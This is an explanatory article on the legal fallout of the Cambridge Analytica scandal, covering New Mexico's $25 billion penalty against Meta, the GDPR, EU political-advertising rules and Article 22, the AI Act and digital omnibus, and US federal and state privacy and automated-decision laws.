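New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. The state argued that a misleading public statement was a separate violation for every person it might have reached. New Mexico had 1.4 million active Facebook users and 2.1 million residents in 2020. For some statements, the jury counted the whole population, including people who had never used Facebook.

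On this method, a single false promise to 1.4 million users is worth up to $7 billion. The 26 statements came to 43,899,720 violations, an average of 1.7 million each, or about 21 for every man, woman and child in the state. Multiplied by $5,000, that makes $219,498,600,000, which is more or less what Meta took in during the whole of 2025. (The jury also found five violations of a different kind, for unconscionable practices, which would add only $25,000.)

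Mathew held that state law justified the full amount but then cut it by almost 89%, to $25 billion. That is about $570 per violation, or $71,000 for each of the 350,000 people whose data the app had exposed. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

Until Meta pays, the debt grows by 15% a year, which is $3.75 billion without compounding. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thought an appeal could take three or four years, according to Hendricks. If Meta appealed for four years and lost, it would owe $15 billion in interest. The state constitution reserves the money for school buildings and other capital projects, so the people whose data the app took would not receive any of it directly.

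### Meta's reply

At the trial, Meta's lawyers called the evidence outdated and said the state had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering material, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection* (2026). After the ruling, C.J. Mahoney, the company's chief legal officer, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and said Meta was confident of winning on appeal.

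The strength of that appeal probably depends on how the violations were counted. Meta's lawyer Matthew Nicholson pointed out in ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw or heard the statements, or that the statements harmed anyone. Peter Ormerod considered this the ruling's most vulnerable point. Eric Goldman suspected a lot of double counting and asked how many times the same company could fool one person. But Daryl Lim noted that the penalty's size alone would not doom it, because the legislature had chosen to allow a penalty for every wilful violation. All three are law professors who spoke to Reuters for Knauth and Novak Jones's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (2026).

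Meta can also argue that the amount violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines, and could take that argument to the US Supreme Court. The state's best answer is that the penalty is meant to deter the company, not to compensate users. The state's lawyers had told Mathew that Meta would change only if the sum was large enough to affect its share price, which rose 2% on the day of the ruling.

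As of 22 October, Knauth and Novak Jones expected Meta to appeal against the verdict and the penalty. Mathew had not yet decided whether to impose other requirements, such as the independent monitor the state wanted.

### What nobody paid for

American authorities mostly charged Facebook and Cambridge Analytica with making false statements. They had few alternatives, since the United States had no general federal privacy law and a broken promise is easier to prove than an unfair use of data. The outcome therefore depended on what the companies had said. If Kogan's survey had stated plainly that the app would take people's names, the FTC would have lost its central charge against him, even if he had scored the same 30 million people.

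Britain's Information Commissioner's Office came closer than any other regulator to punishing political profiling. In its 2018 report, it wrote that it would have imposed a substantial fine on SCL Elections for unfairly processing people's data for political purposes, including the 2016 American campaigns. It did not because the company was insolvent and a fine would have hurt only its creditors.

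Critics can fairly say that the political side of the affair went almost unpunished. The campaigns that bought the profiles were not fined for using them, and no penalty concerned the voters marked "Deterrence". Lawyers for the Federal Election Commission recommended closing the investigation into the campaigns. In Britain, the Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000, largely because its spending on work by AggregateIQ broke legal limits, an offence unrelated to how voters were chosen.

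There is also a good case that the penalties have become disproportionate to the harm. Cambridge Analytica probably never received data on most of the 87 million people, the scores revealed little about any individual, and no one has shown that they changed a vote. $25 billion for a state with 2.1 million people therefore looks arbitrary, especially as it is 54 times what 46 other states and two territories accepted in total.

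These views are compatible, because the penalties were based on neither the political use of the data nor the harm. New Mexico's penalty depended on how many people might have heard Facebook's promises, and the FTC's depended on an order from 2012. An American campaign that bought its data lawfully, used it to predict every voter's personality and did not lie about it would not have committed the main offence in any of these cases.

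## What changed in European and British law?

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, in April 2016, almost two years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. People often describe it as a response to the scandal, probably because it took effect on 25 May 2018, about three weeks after the company announced its closure. The scandal did help bring about later laws on political advertising. Since October 2025, campaigns in the EU have needed people's explicit consent to use their data for targeting political advertisements online, and Meta and Google have stopped selling political advertisements there. The law on automated decisions developed separately. Britain relaxed its rules in February 2026, and the EU is debating whether to do something similar.

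### Would the GDPR have stopped Kogan?

The GDPR would have covered the quiz app even though most of the people affected were American. It applies to organisations established in the EU wherever the people in their databases live, and GSR and SCL Elections were British companies when Britain was still a member. (Britain kept a nearly identical law, the UK GDPR, after leaving.)

Kogan's scoring was clearly profiling, which Article 4 defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests, health, finances or behaviour. An organisation may profile people only if it has a legal ground. The best-known ground is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under Article 7, the organisation must also be able to prove consent, keep the request separate from its other terms, and make consent as easy to withdraw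 as to give.

The consent of the people who installed the app would not have met this standard, because Kogan had misled them and they had not agreed to the sale of their data. Their friends had not given any consent.

Kogan could have tried to rely instead on "legitimate interests", which lets an organisation use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. He would have struggled to explain why 30 million strangers should expect a consultancy to score them. Under Article 14, he would also normally have had to tell the friends within a month that he had their data. An exception applies where telling people would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research. A psychologist doing a university study might have qualified, but a company selling scores to a political consultancy probably would not.

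Article 9 forbids the use of special-category data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. This category includes data revealing political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that it also covers data that reveals such facts only indirectly, so SCL/CA's guess that a voter leaned Republican would have qualified. Personality is not on the list, so the personality scores that made the company notorious, such as those for extraversion, would normally have had less protection than a prediction of party.

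The GDPR's preamble lets member states allow political parties to compile data on people's political opinions where their democratic system requires it, and Britain has such a rule for registered parties. Spain went further in December 2018 with a law that let parties collect political opinions from websites. Spain's Constitutional Court struck down that provision in May 2019 because it lacked adequate safeguards.

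Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including any related profiling, and the organisation then has to stop. Britain's regulator treats campaign messages sent to particular people as direct marketing. But nobody can object to profiling they don't know about, so this right would have been little use to the app users' friends unless Kogan had told them what he was doing.

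Article 22 restricts automated decisions with serious consequences, and probably would not have applied to Kogan's scores or to the advertisements based on them.

The GDPR would therefore have made Kogan's data collection illegal, but the older law already prohibited much of the same conduct. Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for action in wake of Facebook-Cambridge Analytica scandal* reported that the ICO fined Facebook under that law for processing users' data unfairly between 2007 and 2014. The maximum fine changed much more. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which for Facebook in 2017 would have been about $1.6 billion, or about 2,500 times the £500,000 it paid.

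### What the scandal did change

The scandal changed British law within ten weeks. On 19 March 2018 the ICO said it would seek a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica, but a judge did not grant one until 23 March. Parliament was already considering a bill to accompany the GDPR. Ministers amended it to let the ICO demand information urgently and to make it a crime to destroy evidence the ICO had requested. The bill became the Data Protection Act 2018 on 23 May.

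Britain did less to regulate political targeting. The Elections Act 2022 requires digital political advertisements to show who is behind them, but doesn't limit how campaigns choose their audience.

In its *Resolution on the use of Facebook users' data by Cambridge Analytica* (2018), the European Parliament found that Facebook had broken EU law and breached the trust of EU citizens, up to 2.7 million of whom were affected. Its members called for EU bodies to audit Facebook and for governments to update their electoral laws, according to the Parliament's press release *Facebook-Cambridge Analytica*. They also wanted labels on paid political advertisements and a ban on profiling for electoral purposes, as Daily Research News Online reported in *EU Seeks Full Facebook Audit* (2018).

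The resolution had no legal force, because only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose EU laws. The Commission had published its own election measures the month before, citing the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica case. One of them, a very narrow measure that followed directly from the scandal, became law in March 2019. It allows fines on European political parties (alliances of national parties) that exploit a breach of data protection rules to influence a European election.

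The Digital Services Act of 2022 affects far more people. It bans online platforms from showing anyone advertisements based on profiling with special-category data, or showing children advertisements based on any profiling. The evidence that Cambridge Analytica caused the Act is weaker, because it also covers illegal goods, hate speech and many other problems that had worried legislators for years. The Act also left a gap for political campaigns, since it binds platforms but not the parties or consultants who draw up voter lists.

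The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), on political advertising, fills much of that gap. Officially, it responded to concern about information manipulation and foreign interference in elections, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. But its preamble also warns about microtargeting with inferred data on people's political opinions, which fairly describes SCL/CA's business. The regulation also uses a network of election authorities that the Commission recommended in its 2018 measures. Given its worries about Russia, the EU might well have regulated political advertising without the scandal, but it seems less likely to have written such strict rules on targeting.

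### When can a campaign target someone?

The targeting rules apply to online political advertising, which includes advertisements from parties and candidates and also paid messages from anyone else designed to influence a vote or a law. If choosing the audience involves personal data, the advertisement must pass all of these tests:

1. Whoever controls the data collected it from the person concerned. Data from brokers, friends or other third parties is not allowed.
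2. The person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. Nobody used special-category data to profile the person. This includes guesses about political or religious beliefs based on harmless-looking data, whether or not the guesses are correct, and consent makes no difference.
4. The person is not known to be at least a year too young to vote.

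People who refuse consent must still be able to use the service, without political advertising. If they have set their browser or device to signal a refusal, the site generally can't ask them again. A party can still send newsletters to its members, former members and subscribers using the details they gave it, as long as it doesn't use personal data to choose who gets which message.

SCL/CA would have failed almost every test. It got data on the friends from Kogan and the installers, and voter and consumer data from brokers, so all of that data would have failed the first test. Nobody had consented to the use of their data for political advertising. Predicting voters' party would have been illegal even with their consent.

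Some psychographic targeting would probably still be legal, though. For example, a party could run its own personality quiz, get separate and explicit consent to use the answers for political advertising, and show a lively advertisement to extraverts and a quiet one to introverts. Personality is not special-category data, so the party would probably be within the law as long as it did not use the answers to infer anyone's politics or mental health. The EU has banned targeting by predicted party support, which campaigns have good reason to think useful, but has left room for targeting by personality, though there is much less evidence that this works.

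The regulation applies the same tests to "ad-delivery techniques", such as the Facebook software that chose who in an audience saw each advertisement, which complicated the cosmetics experiment. A party that asked Facebook to advertise to everyone in Belgium would still need consent if Facebook used people's data to find the Belgians most likely to respond.

Each targeted advertisement must also come with an explanation of which groups it targeted, what kinds of data were used and whether AI was involved. The largest platforms must keep political advertisements in a public archive for seven years. Facebook had no such archive in 2016.

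The preamble suggests that platforms could let advertisers combine no more than five categories of data. This limit would probably not make targeting much less persuasive, since Tappin and colleagues found that targeting by one well-chosen characteristic worked as well as targeting by several.

### Why Meta and Google left

The rules applied in full from 10 October 2025, but by then neither Meta nor Google would sell the advertisements covered by the rules. Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop serving political advertisements in the EU before the regulation took effect. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, which also covered advertisements on social issues. Both companies complained that the rules were unworkable or legally uncertain.

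Their complaint about uncertainty had some basis. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* reports that the Commission published its guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before the rules applied. Its deadline for the technical details of the new European archive was six months later. The definition of political advertising is also broad, and a platform may find it hard to tell whether a charity's advertisement about domestic violence is meant to influence a law.

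But the regulation didn't force either company to leave. A platform can still show political advertisements without using personal data, for example by placing them next to news about an election. Meta's advertising business depends on software that uses people's data to predict who will respond, so Meta would have had to build a separate system for a small part of its sales.

*Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an encyclopaedia article, summarises objections from Eva Simon, who wrote in EUobserver about Google's decision. Her objections include the broad definition, the risk of discouraging speech on subjects such as abortion, and the burden on smaller businesses. She also thought that relying on a few dominant platforms could distort democracy, because one of them can remove a main channel for campaigning.

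New parties and small charities probably lost the most. A prime minister with a million followers can reach voters without paying, but an unknown candidate often can't. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Erika Franklin Fowler and colleagues, 2021) found that a much wider range of American candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, which suggests that cheap online advertising had helped smaller campaigns take part. Journalists and researchers also lost some information about campaigns, because an archive of paid advertisements doesn't include a party's ordinary posts.

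The withdrawal probably helped well-known politicians and anyone whose posts spread without payment. Angry or sensational posts may have an advantage there. It also helped voters who disliked political advertising or objected to the use of their data. These are mostly predictions based on who relied on advertising, not measurements from elections. Since a single political advertisement has little effect on how people vote, the withdrawal may not have lost any party many votes, although parties also use advertisements to recruit volunteers and make new candidates known.

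### Why a credit score can be a decision and an advertisement usually isn't

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a computer makes about someone without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

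The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency explained the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender had refused the loan.

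In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, applicants would have to ask for an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would have no duty to give one. The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects.

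A second case, against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, settled what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer had a right to a clear account of how the check had used her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. For example, a company could tell an applicant that they would have passed with €300 more in monthly income. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

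A targeted advertisement may also involve an automated decision, since a program chooses who sees it. In guidelines finalised in February 2018, a month before the scandal, European privacy regulators said that such advertisements usually fall outside Article 22 because their effect on people is not significant enough. They thought this was true of a fashion shop's advertisement aimed at women in a particular age group in Brussels. They made exceptions for more intrusive targeting, such as repeatedly offering expensive loans to people in financial trouble.

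Political advertising is harder to classify than product advertising because a vote matters more than a purchase. But even if an advertisement won over 0.5% of the people who saw it, which is a generous assumption, it would change nothing for 199 viewers out of 200, and the other one would still have made up their own mind. A loan refusal, by contrast, affects every applicant refused. The test in Article 22 is the effect on one person, whereas political targeting matters mainly because of small effects on a great many people, so separate rules for it make sense.

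The voters whom the Trump campaign marked "Deterrence" would have had a better argument, because someone whom an advertisement discourages from voting loses their say in the election. But they would probably still have to show that the advertisement significantly affected them, which would be very hard.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if the distortion seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The law firm CMS (2026) says the ban has been enforceable since 2 February 2025.

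Cambridge Analytica's marketing might have fitted that description better than its work did. The company told customers it could exploit voters' hidden fears, but showing an upbeat advertisement to agreeable people is ordinary persuasion, and the evidence suggests it has little effect. Under the Commission's guidelines, personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself.

The Act also has a "high-risk" category, which includes systems that judge whether people are creditworthy and systems intended to influence how people vote. Companies can sell high-risk systems, but must assess their risks, document how they work, make human oversight possible and check their accuracy.

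An exception covers tools whose output voters do not directly see, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. A chatbot that a party builds to argue with undecided voters would therefore clearly be high-risk. A program like SCL/CA's is a less clear case, because voters would see the advertisements but never the scores behind them. A general-purpose chatbot would not be high-risk merely because some people asked it about an election.

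### Relaxing the rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", two packages of changes meant to make EU technology law simpler and cheaper to follow. The AI package came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems meant to influence voting have the same new date. The package kept every existing ban intact and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains.

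The data package is still under negotiation. The Commission proposed replacing Article 22's right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed under the same three conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission. The new wording might have made little difference by itself, because the conditions would have stayed the same.

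The proposed change to the contract exception would probably have mattered more. At present, a company can make an automated decision if it is "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, this exception almost never applies, since a bank could always pay an employee to read the application. The Commission's version would allow the automated decision even if a human could have made it. Almost any online lender could use the exception, though applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention.

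The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, resisted parts of this. Its draft of 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026) restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions and moved the point about contracts to the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but doesn't bind them in the same way.

The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse or charge for people's requests for their own data if they made them for purposes other than protecting that data. This could have affected people investigating a company like SCL/CA. David Carroll, the American professor, began his legal fight with such a request to SCL Elections, and the company might have argued that he was really pursuing a political campaign. Under the Council's May draft, a company would have to show that the person intended to abuse the right of access.

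The packages also address research, which was Kogan's original justification for the app. The Commission's definition of scientific research would have expressly allowed research with a commercial aim. The Council's draft instead required researchers to work independently and produce results that others can check. Kogan's sale of scores to SCL/CA would be hard to call research under either definition, but a looser definition might have made his data collection easier to defend.

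The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed on their negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Privacy was not the only reason, since Germany also wanted to let websites ask for tracking consent more often. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), and Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027. Only then can the institutions negotiate a final text, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

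The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British company can now generally let a computer make significant decisions about people if it tells them, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and offers human intervention. The tighter rules still apply to decisions based on special-category data. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes the change to automated decisions and the new freedom to reuse data for AI as together the biggest departure from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

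The differences are easiest to see for a lender whose program refuses applicants without any human involvement:

| | EU law at the end of 2026 | Commission's proposal | Britain since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed on the same three conditions | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Could it matter that a human could have decided? | Yes, if the lender relies on the contract exception | No | No, unless special-category data is involved |
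| Can the applicant ask for a human to step in? | Yes, for decisions based on contract or consent | Yes, for the same decisions | Yes |

None of these changes would make it legal to collect people's data by lying to them. They also do not affect the EU's rules on political targeting, which never applied in Britain.

### The case for and against

Supporters of the omnibus point first to savings for businesses, which the Commission put at €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). But a report listed in *Digitaler Omnibus* pointed out that the Commission proposed the package without fully assessing its consequences. The savings figure also doesn't measure what people would lose.

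A better argument is that human decisions are not always better than automated ones. Under a strict ban, a bank can hire someone to approve the computer's decisions after a glance, which adds cost without helping anyone. A loan officer who actually makes the decisions may be slower, less consistent and more prejudiced than the program. Allowing automated decisions and giving people a proper way to challenge them could serve people better.

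Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that regulators are largely to blame. In this view, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, has read the GDPR so broadly that companies can't tell what is allowed. The Council's draft would have the Board write more guidelines, including on profiling decisions under Article 22, and courts generally can't review guidelines. This is a fair complaint about accountability, even for someone who wants strict privacy rules.

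Opponents argue that safeguards applied after a decision rely too much on the person with the least power. A refused applicant has to understand the letter, know their rights and find time to complain, while a ban would protect them even if they did none of this. In a study covered by the same report in *Digitaler Omnibus*, the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, also objected to making automated decisions easier and to limiting data requests.

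In Britain, the ICO welcomed the clearer rules, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. Mondaq expected campaigners to see them as weaker protection and said the EU might stop letting personal data flow freely to Britain. But the European Commission renewed its approval of those transfers in December 2025.

A right to challenge a decision helps only people who know the decision was made. People who are refused a loan know, but the 30 million voters Kogan scored had no idea. A rule that applies even if nobody complains, like the EU's ban on using inferred political opinions to target advertisements, protects people much better against that kind of profiling.

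## What changed in American law and in Facebook's own rules?

By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. Its members disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, and whether it should let people sue companies that break it. California passed its own law within four months of the scandal, and at least 21 other states have followed. From January 2027, California and Colorado will also regulate automated decisions about things like loans and jobs, but not about who sees an advertisement. Facebook made its most important change before the scandal, when it ended most apps' access to friends' data. Its later restrictions made a repeat less likely but also shut out many researchers. Political campaigns can still buy most of the kinds of data that SCL/CA held.

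### Why is there still no federal privacy law?

A federal law looked likely in April 2018. Forty-four senators questioned Zuckerberg at the first hearing, and that day two Democratic senators introduced a bill requiring online companies to get people's permission before using or selling their data. At the second hearing, Zuckerberg told members of the House that some regulation was "inevitable", but the bill never came to a vote.

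Facebook had also just endorsed the Honest Ads Act, which three senators had introduced in October 2017 in response to Russian advertising during the 2016 campaign. The bill would have extended the disclosure rules for political advertisements on television and radio to the internet. Large platforms would have had to keep a public file of these advertisements and describe the audience each one targeted. The House twice passed the bill as part of larger election bills, which failed in the Senate. The Federal Election Commission tightened its rules on "paid for by" notices for online advertisements in 2023, but did not require platforms to keep a public file.

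General privacy bills in Congress have failed mostly over private lawsuits and preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Businesses want preemption because they would rather follow one set of rules than dozens. A federal law would help people in states without privacy laws of their own, but Californians would lose protection if its rules were weaker than California's. Congress could set a minimum and let states go further, as it did for medical records, but then businesses would not get the single standard that is their main reason for supporting a law.

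Private lawsuits matter because regulators can't pursue every violation. An Illinois law lets people sue over the misuse of face and fingerprint data, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million under that law for identifying people in photos without their consent. Supporters say this proves that the right to sue works. Opponents argue that the law lets lawyers extract large settlements for technical breaches that hurt nobody, and that small businesses can't afford to fight these suits.

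The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to passing. It would have limited the data companies could collect, overridden most state privacy laws, and let people sue companies starting two years after it took effect. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, with two California Democrats opposed. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, objected that it did not protect people as well as her state's law, and the full House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, thought its enforcement was too weak.

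Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, her Republican counterpart in the House, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Their first draft would also have let people opt out of having an algorithm make important decisions about them. The House version dropped that right and a ban on discriminatory uses of data, apparently to win over Republicans, and lost the support of civil rights groups as a result. Republican leaders still objected, partly because the bill allowed private lawsuits, and the committee cancelled its vote at the last minute.

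House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), it would let people delete and correct their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used for decisions with a legal effect. Democrats disliked that the bill would override state laws on the same subjects and let only the FTC and state attorneys general enforce it. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC, a privacy campaign group, told the June hearing that businesses could keep using data "however they please as long as they disclose it" in policies that few people read. Cliff Bentz, a Republican member, admitted that he often scrolls quickly through such policies and clicks "yes".

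In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the chance of a federal privacy law passing before the end of the year "vanishingly small". *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) also quotes a lawyer who thought Congress had higher priorities, such as the economy and immigration. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). A bill that broadly preempts state law and doesn't allow private lawsuits therefore looks even less likely to pass, and President Trump could veto a Democratic alternative.

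Congress has made more progress on narrower subjects. A 2024 law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. It would not have stopped sales to SCL/CA, which was British and had American investors. In 2026 the House passed a bill on children's privacy and safety. Its backers had agreed to include provisions on data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that key senators opposed the bill as too weak on the big technology companies.

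### How California acted first

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, started his campaign for a California privacy law before the scandal. He proposed a ballot initiative, which voters can pass into law without the legislature's approval. His measure would have let people stop companies from selling or sharing their personal data. Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to a committee opposing it.

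After the scandal, Mactaggart's supporters publicly called on Facebook to drop its opposition, KQED reported, and the campaign's president, Mary Ross, took a letter to its headquarters. On 11 April, as Zuckerberg finished his second day of testimony, news broke that Facebook would stop funding the committee. Facebook said it wanted to focus on "supporting reasonable privacy measures in California", according to Governing. Ross credited the public outcry and the pressure of the hearings, NPR reported. But the committee's spokesman told CalMatters (2018) that Facebook still opposed the initiative and had not asked for its $200,000 back.

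Mactaggart collected 625,000 signatures, almost twice as many as he needed. The companies could then expect an expensive fight, and by some accounts they were ready to spend $100 million on it (IVN, *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country*, 2018). If they lost, the resulting law would be hard for the legislature to amend. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable bill by 28 June. Legislators presented one on 21 June (Hunton, 2018) and passed it on the deadline. The Senate voted 36–0 and the Assembly 73–0 (LegiScan, *CA AB375*, 2018).

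The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) cites Cambridge Analytica in its opening findings. Senator Bob Hertzberg, who helped write the bill, told reporters it covered "issues related to Cambridge Analytica", according to IVN's *California Wave*. The scandal clearly helped the bill pass, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Its clearest effect was to make Facebook stop funding the opposition to the ballot initiative, which was already under way. The initiative's deadline explains the legislature's hurry better than the hearings do. CALPIRG, a consumer group, also credited the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax.

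### What the California law does

The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020. It lets Californians find out what data a business holds about them and what kinds of company receive it, have the data deleted, and tell the business to stop selling it. The act counts inferences as personal data, so a Californian could ask a company like SCL/CA for their predicted personality score as well as the data used to predict it.

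However, a business may sell an adult's data until that adult objects, and people can sue only over certain data breaches. Mactaggart had thanked Nicole Ozer of the ACLU, a civil liberties group, for her help with the bill. That night she said, in a statement published by IAPP, that the bill "utterly fails" to provide the protection the public had demanded since the scandal.

In November 2020 California's voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act, another initiative backed by Mactaggart. It set up a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), and let people correct their data and refuse to have it shared for targeted advertising. They can also limit the use of sensitive data, such as data about their health, religion or sexual orientation. The act doesn't treat political opinions as sensitive data, although European law does.

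By June 2026, 22 states had general privacy laws. Most let people opt out and require permission in advance only for sensitive data. A few go further. Quinlan reports that Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data and that Delaware will require businesses to investigate the third parties that receive people's data and document what they find. Facebook did not investigate Kogan in this way.

### Automated decisions in California and Colorado

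The 2020 initiative also required the new agency to write rules on automated decisions. State officials approved them in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules apply to "significant decisions" about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must tell people before it uses a program to make such a decision and, if they ask, explain how the program produced its result. It must also let them either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions for hiring and admissions.

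The agency's March 2024 draft also covered profiling for behavioural advertising, which means choosing advertisements based on what people do online, according to a CPPA summary. Technology companies and business groups lobbied heavily against the draft rules, IAPP reported, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful. The agency then dropped the advertising duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final rules exclude "advertising to a consumer", although people can still refuse to have their data sold or shared for it, according to AdExchanger, a trade publication. Unlike the European Union, California did not write separate rules for political targeting.

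Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one on 14 May 2026, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) describes. The original never took effect. The new law starts on the same day as California's rules and covers the same five areas, plus insurance and essential government services. It applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

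California and Colorado differ most in how much a program has to contribute to a decision before their rules apply, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Suppose a bank's program gives a loan applicant a low score. A loan officer who understands the score and has the authority to approve the loan reads the rest of the application and turns the applicant down. California's rules would not apply, because a human properly made the decision. Colorado's would apply if the score affected the result and was more than a trivial factor. The bank would then have to explain the decision and the program's part in it. The applicant could correct a wrong income figure, but not the score itself, and could ask for a human to reconsider.

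These rules add less for loan applicants than they seem to, because federal law has required American lenders since the 1970s to tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal. The new rules probably matter more to people applying for a job or a flat.

Colorado's law also doesn't let individuals sue. Until 2030, businesses will have 60 days to fix most violations before the attorney general can act, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). In October the attorney general's office was still working on the detailed rules and planned to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least another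 year.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

Congress might still override laws like Colorado's. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the plan by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such challenges can delay or defeat a state law, but they don't mean that Congress has approved a national standard.

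Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a more modest proposal by a Republican and a Democrat in the House. It would override state laws on AI *development*, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Depending on the final wording, state rules on how a bank or an employer uses a program might survive. Smith expects differing state laws to remain after the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

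### What Facebook changed

By 2018 Facebook had already stopped most apps from collecting data about their users' friends, so its new restrictions mainly protected the people who installed the apps. From that April, apps needed Facebook's approval to see their users' likes, posts or photos. Facebook also stopped giving apps people's religious and political views, and cut off an app's access to a person's data if that person had not used the app for three months. NPR (2018) reported that Facebook was also starting to notify the people affected by the scandal and would pay a bounty to anyone who exposed a developer misusing data.

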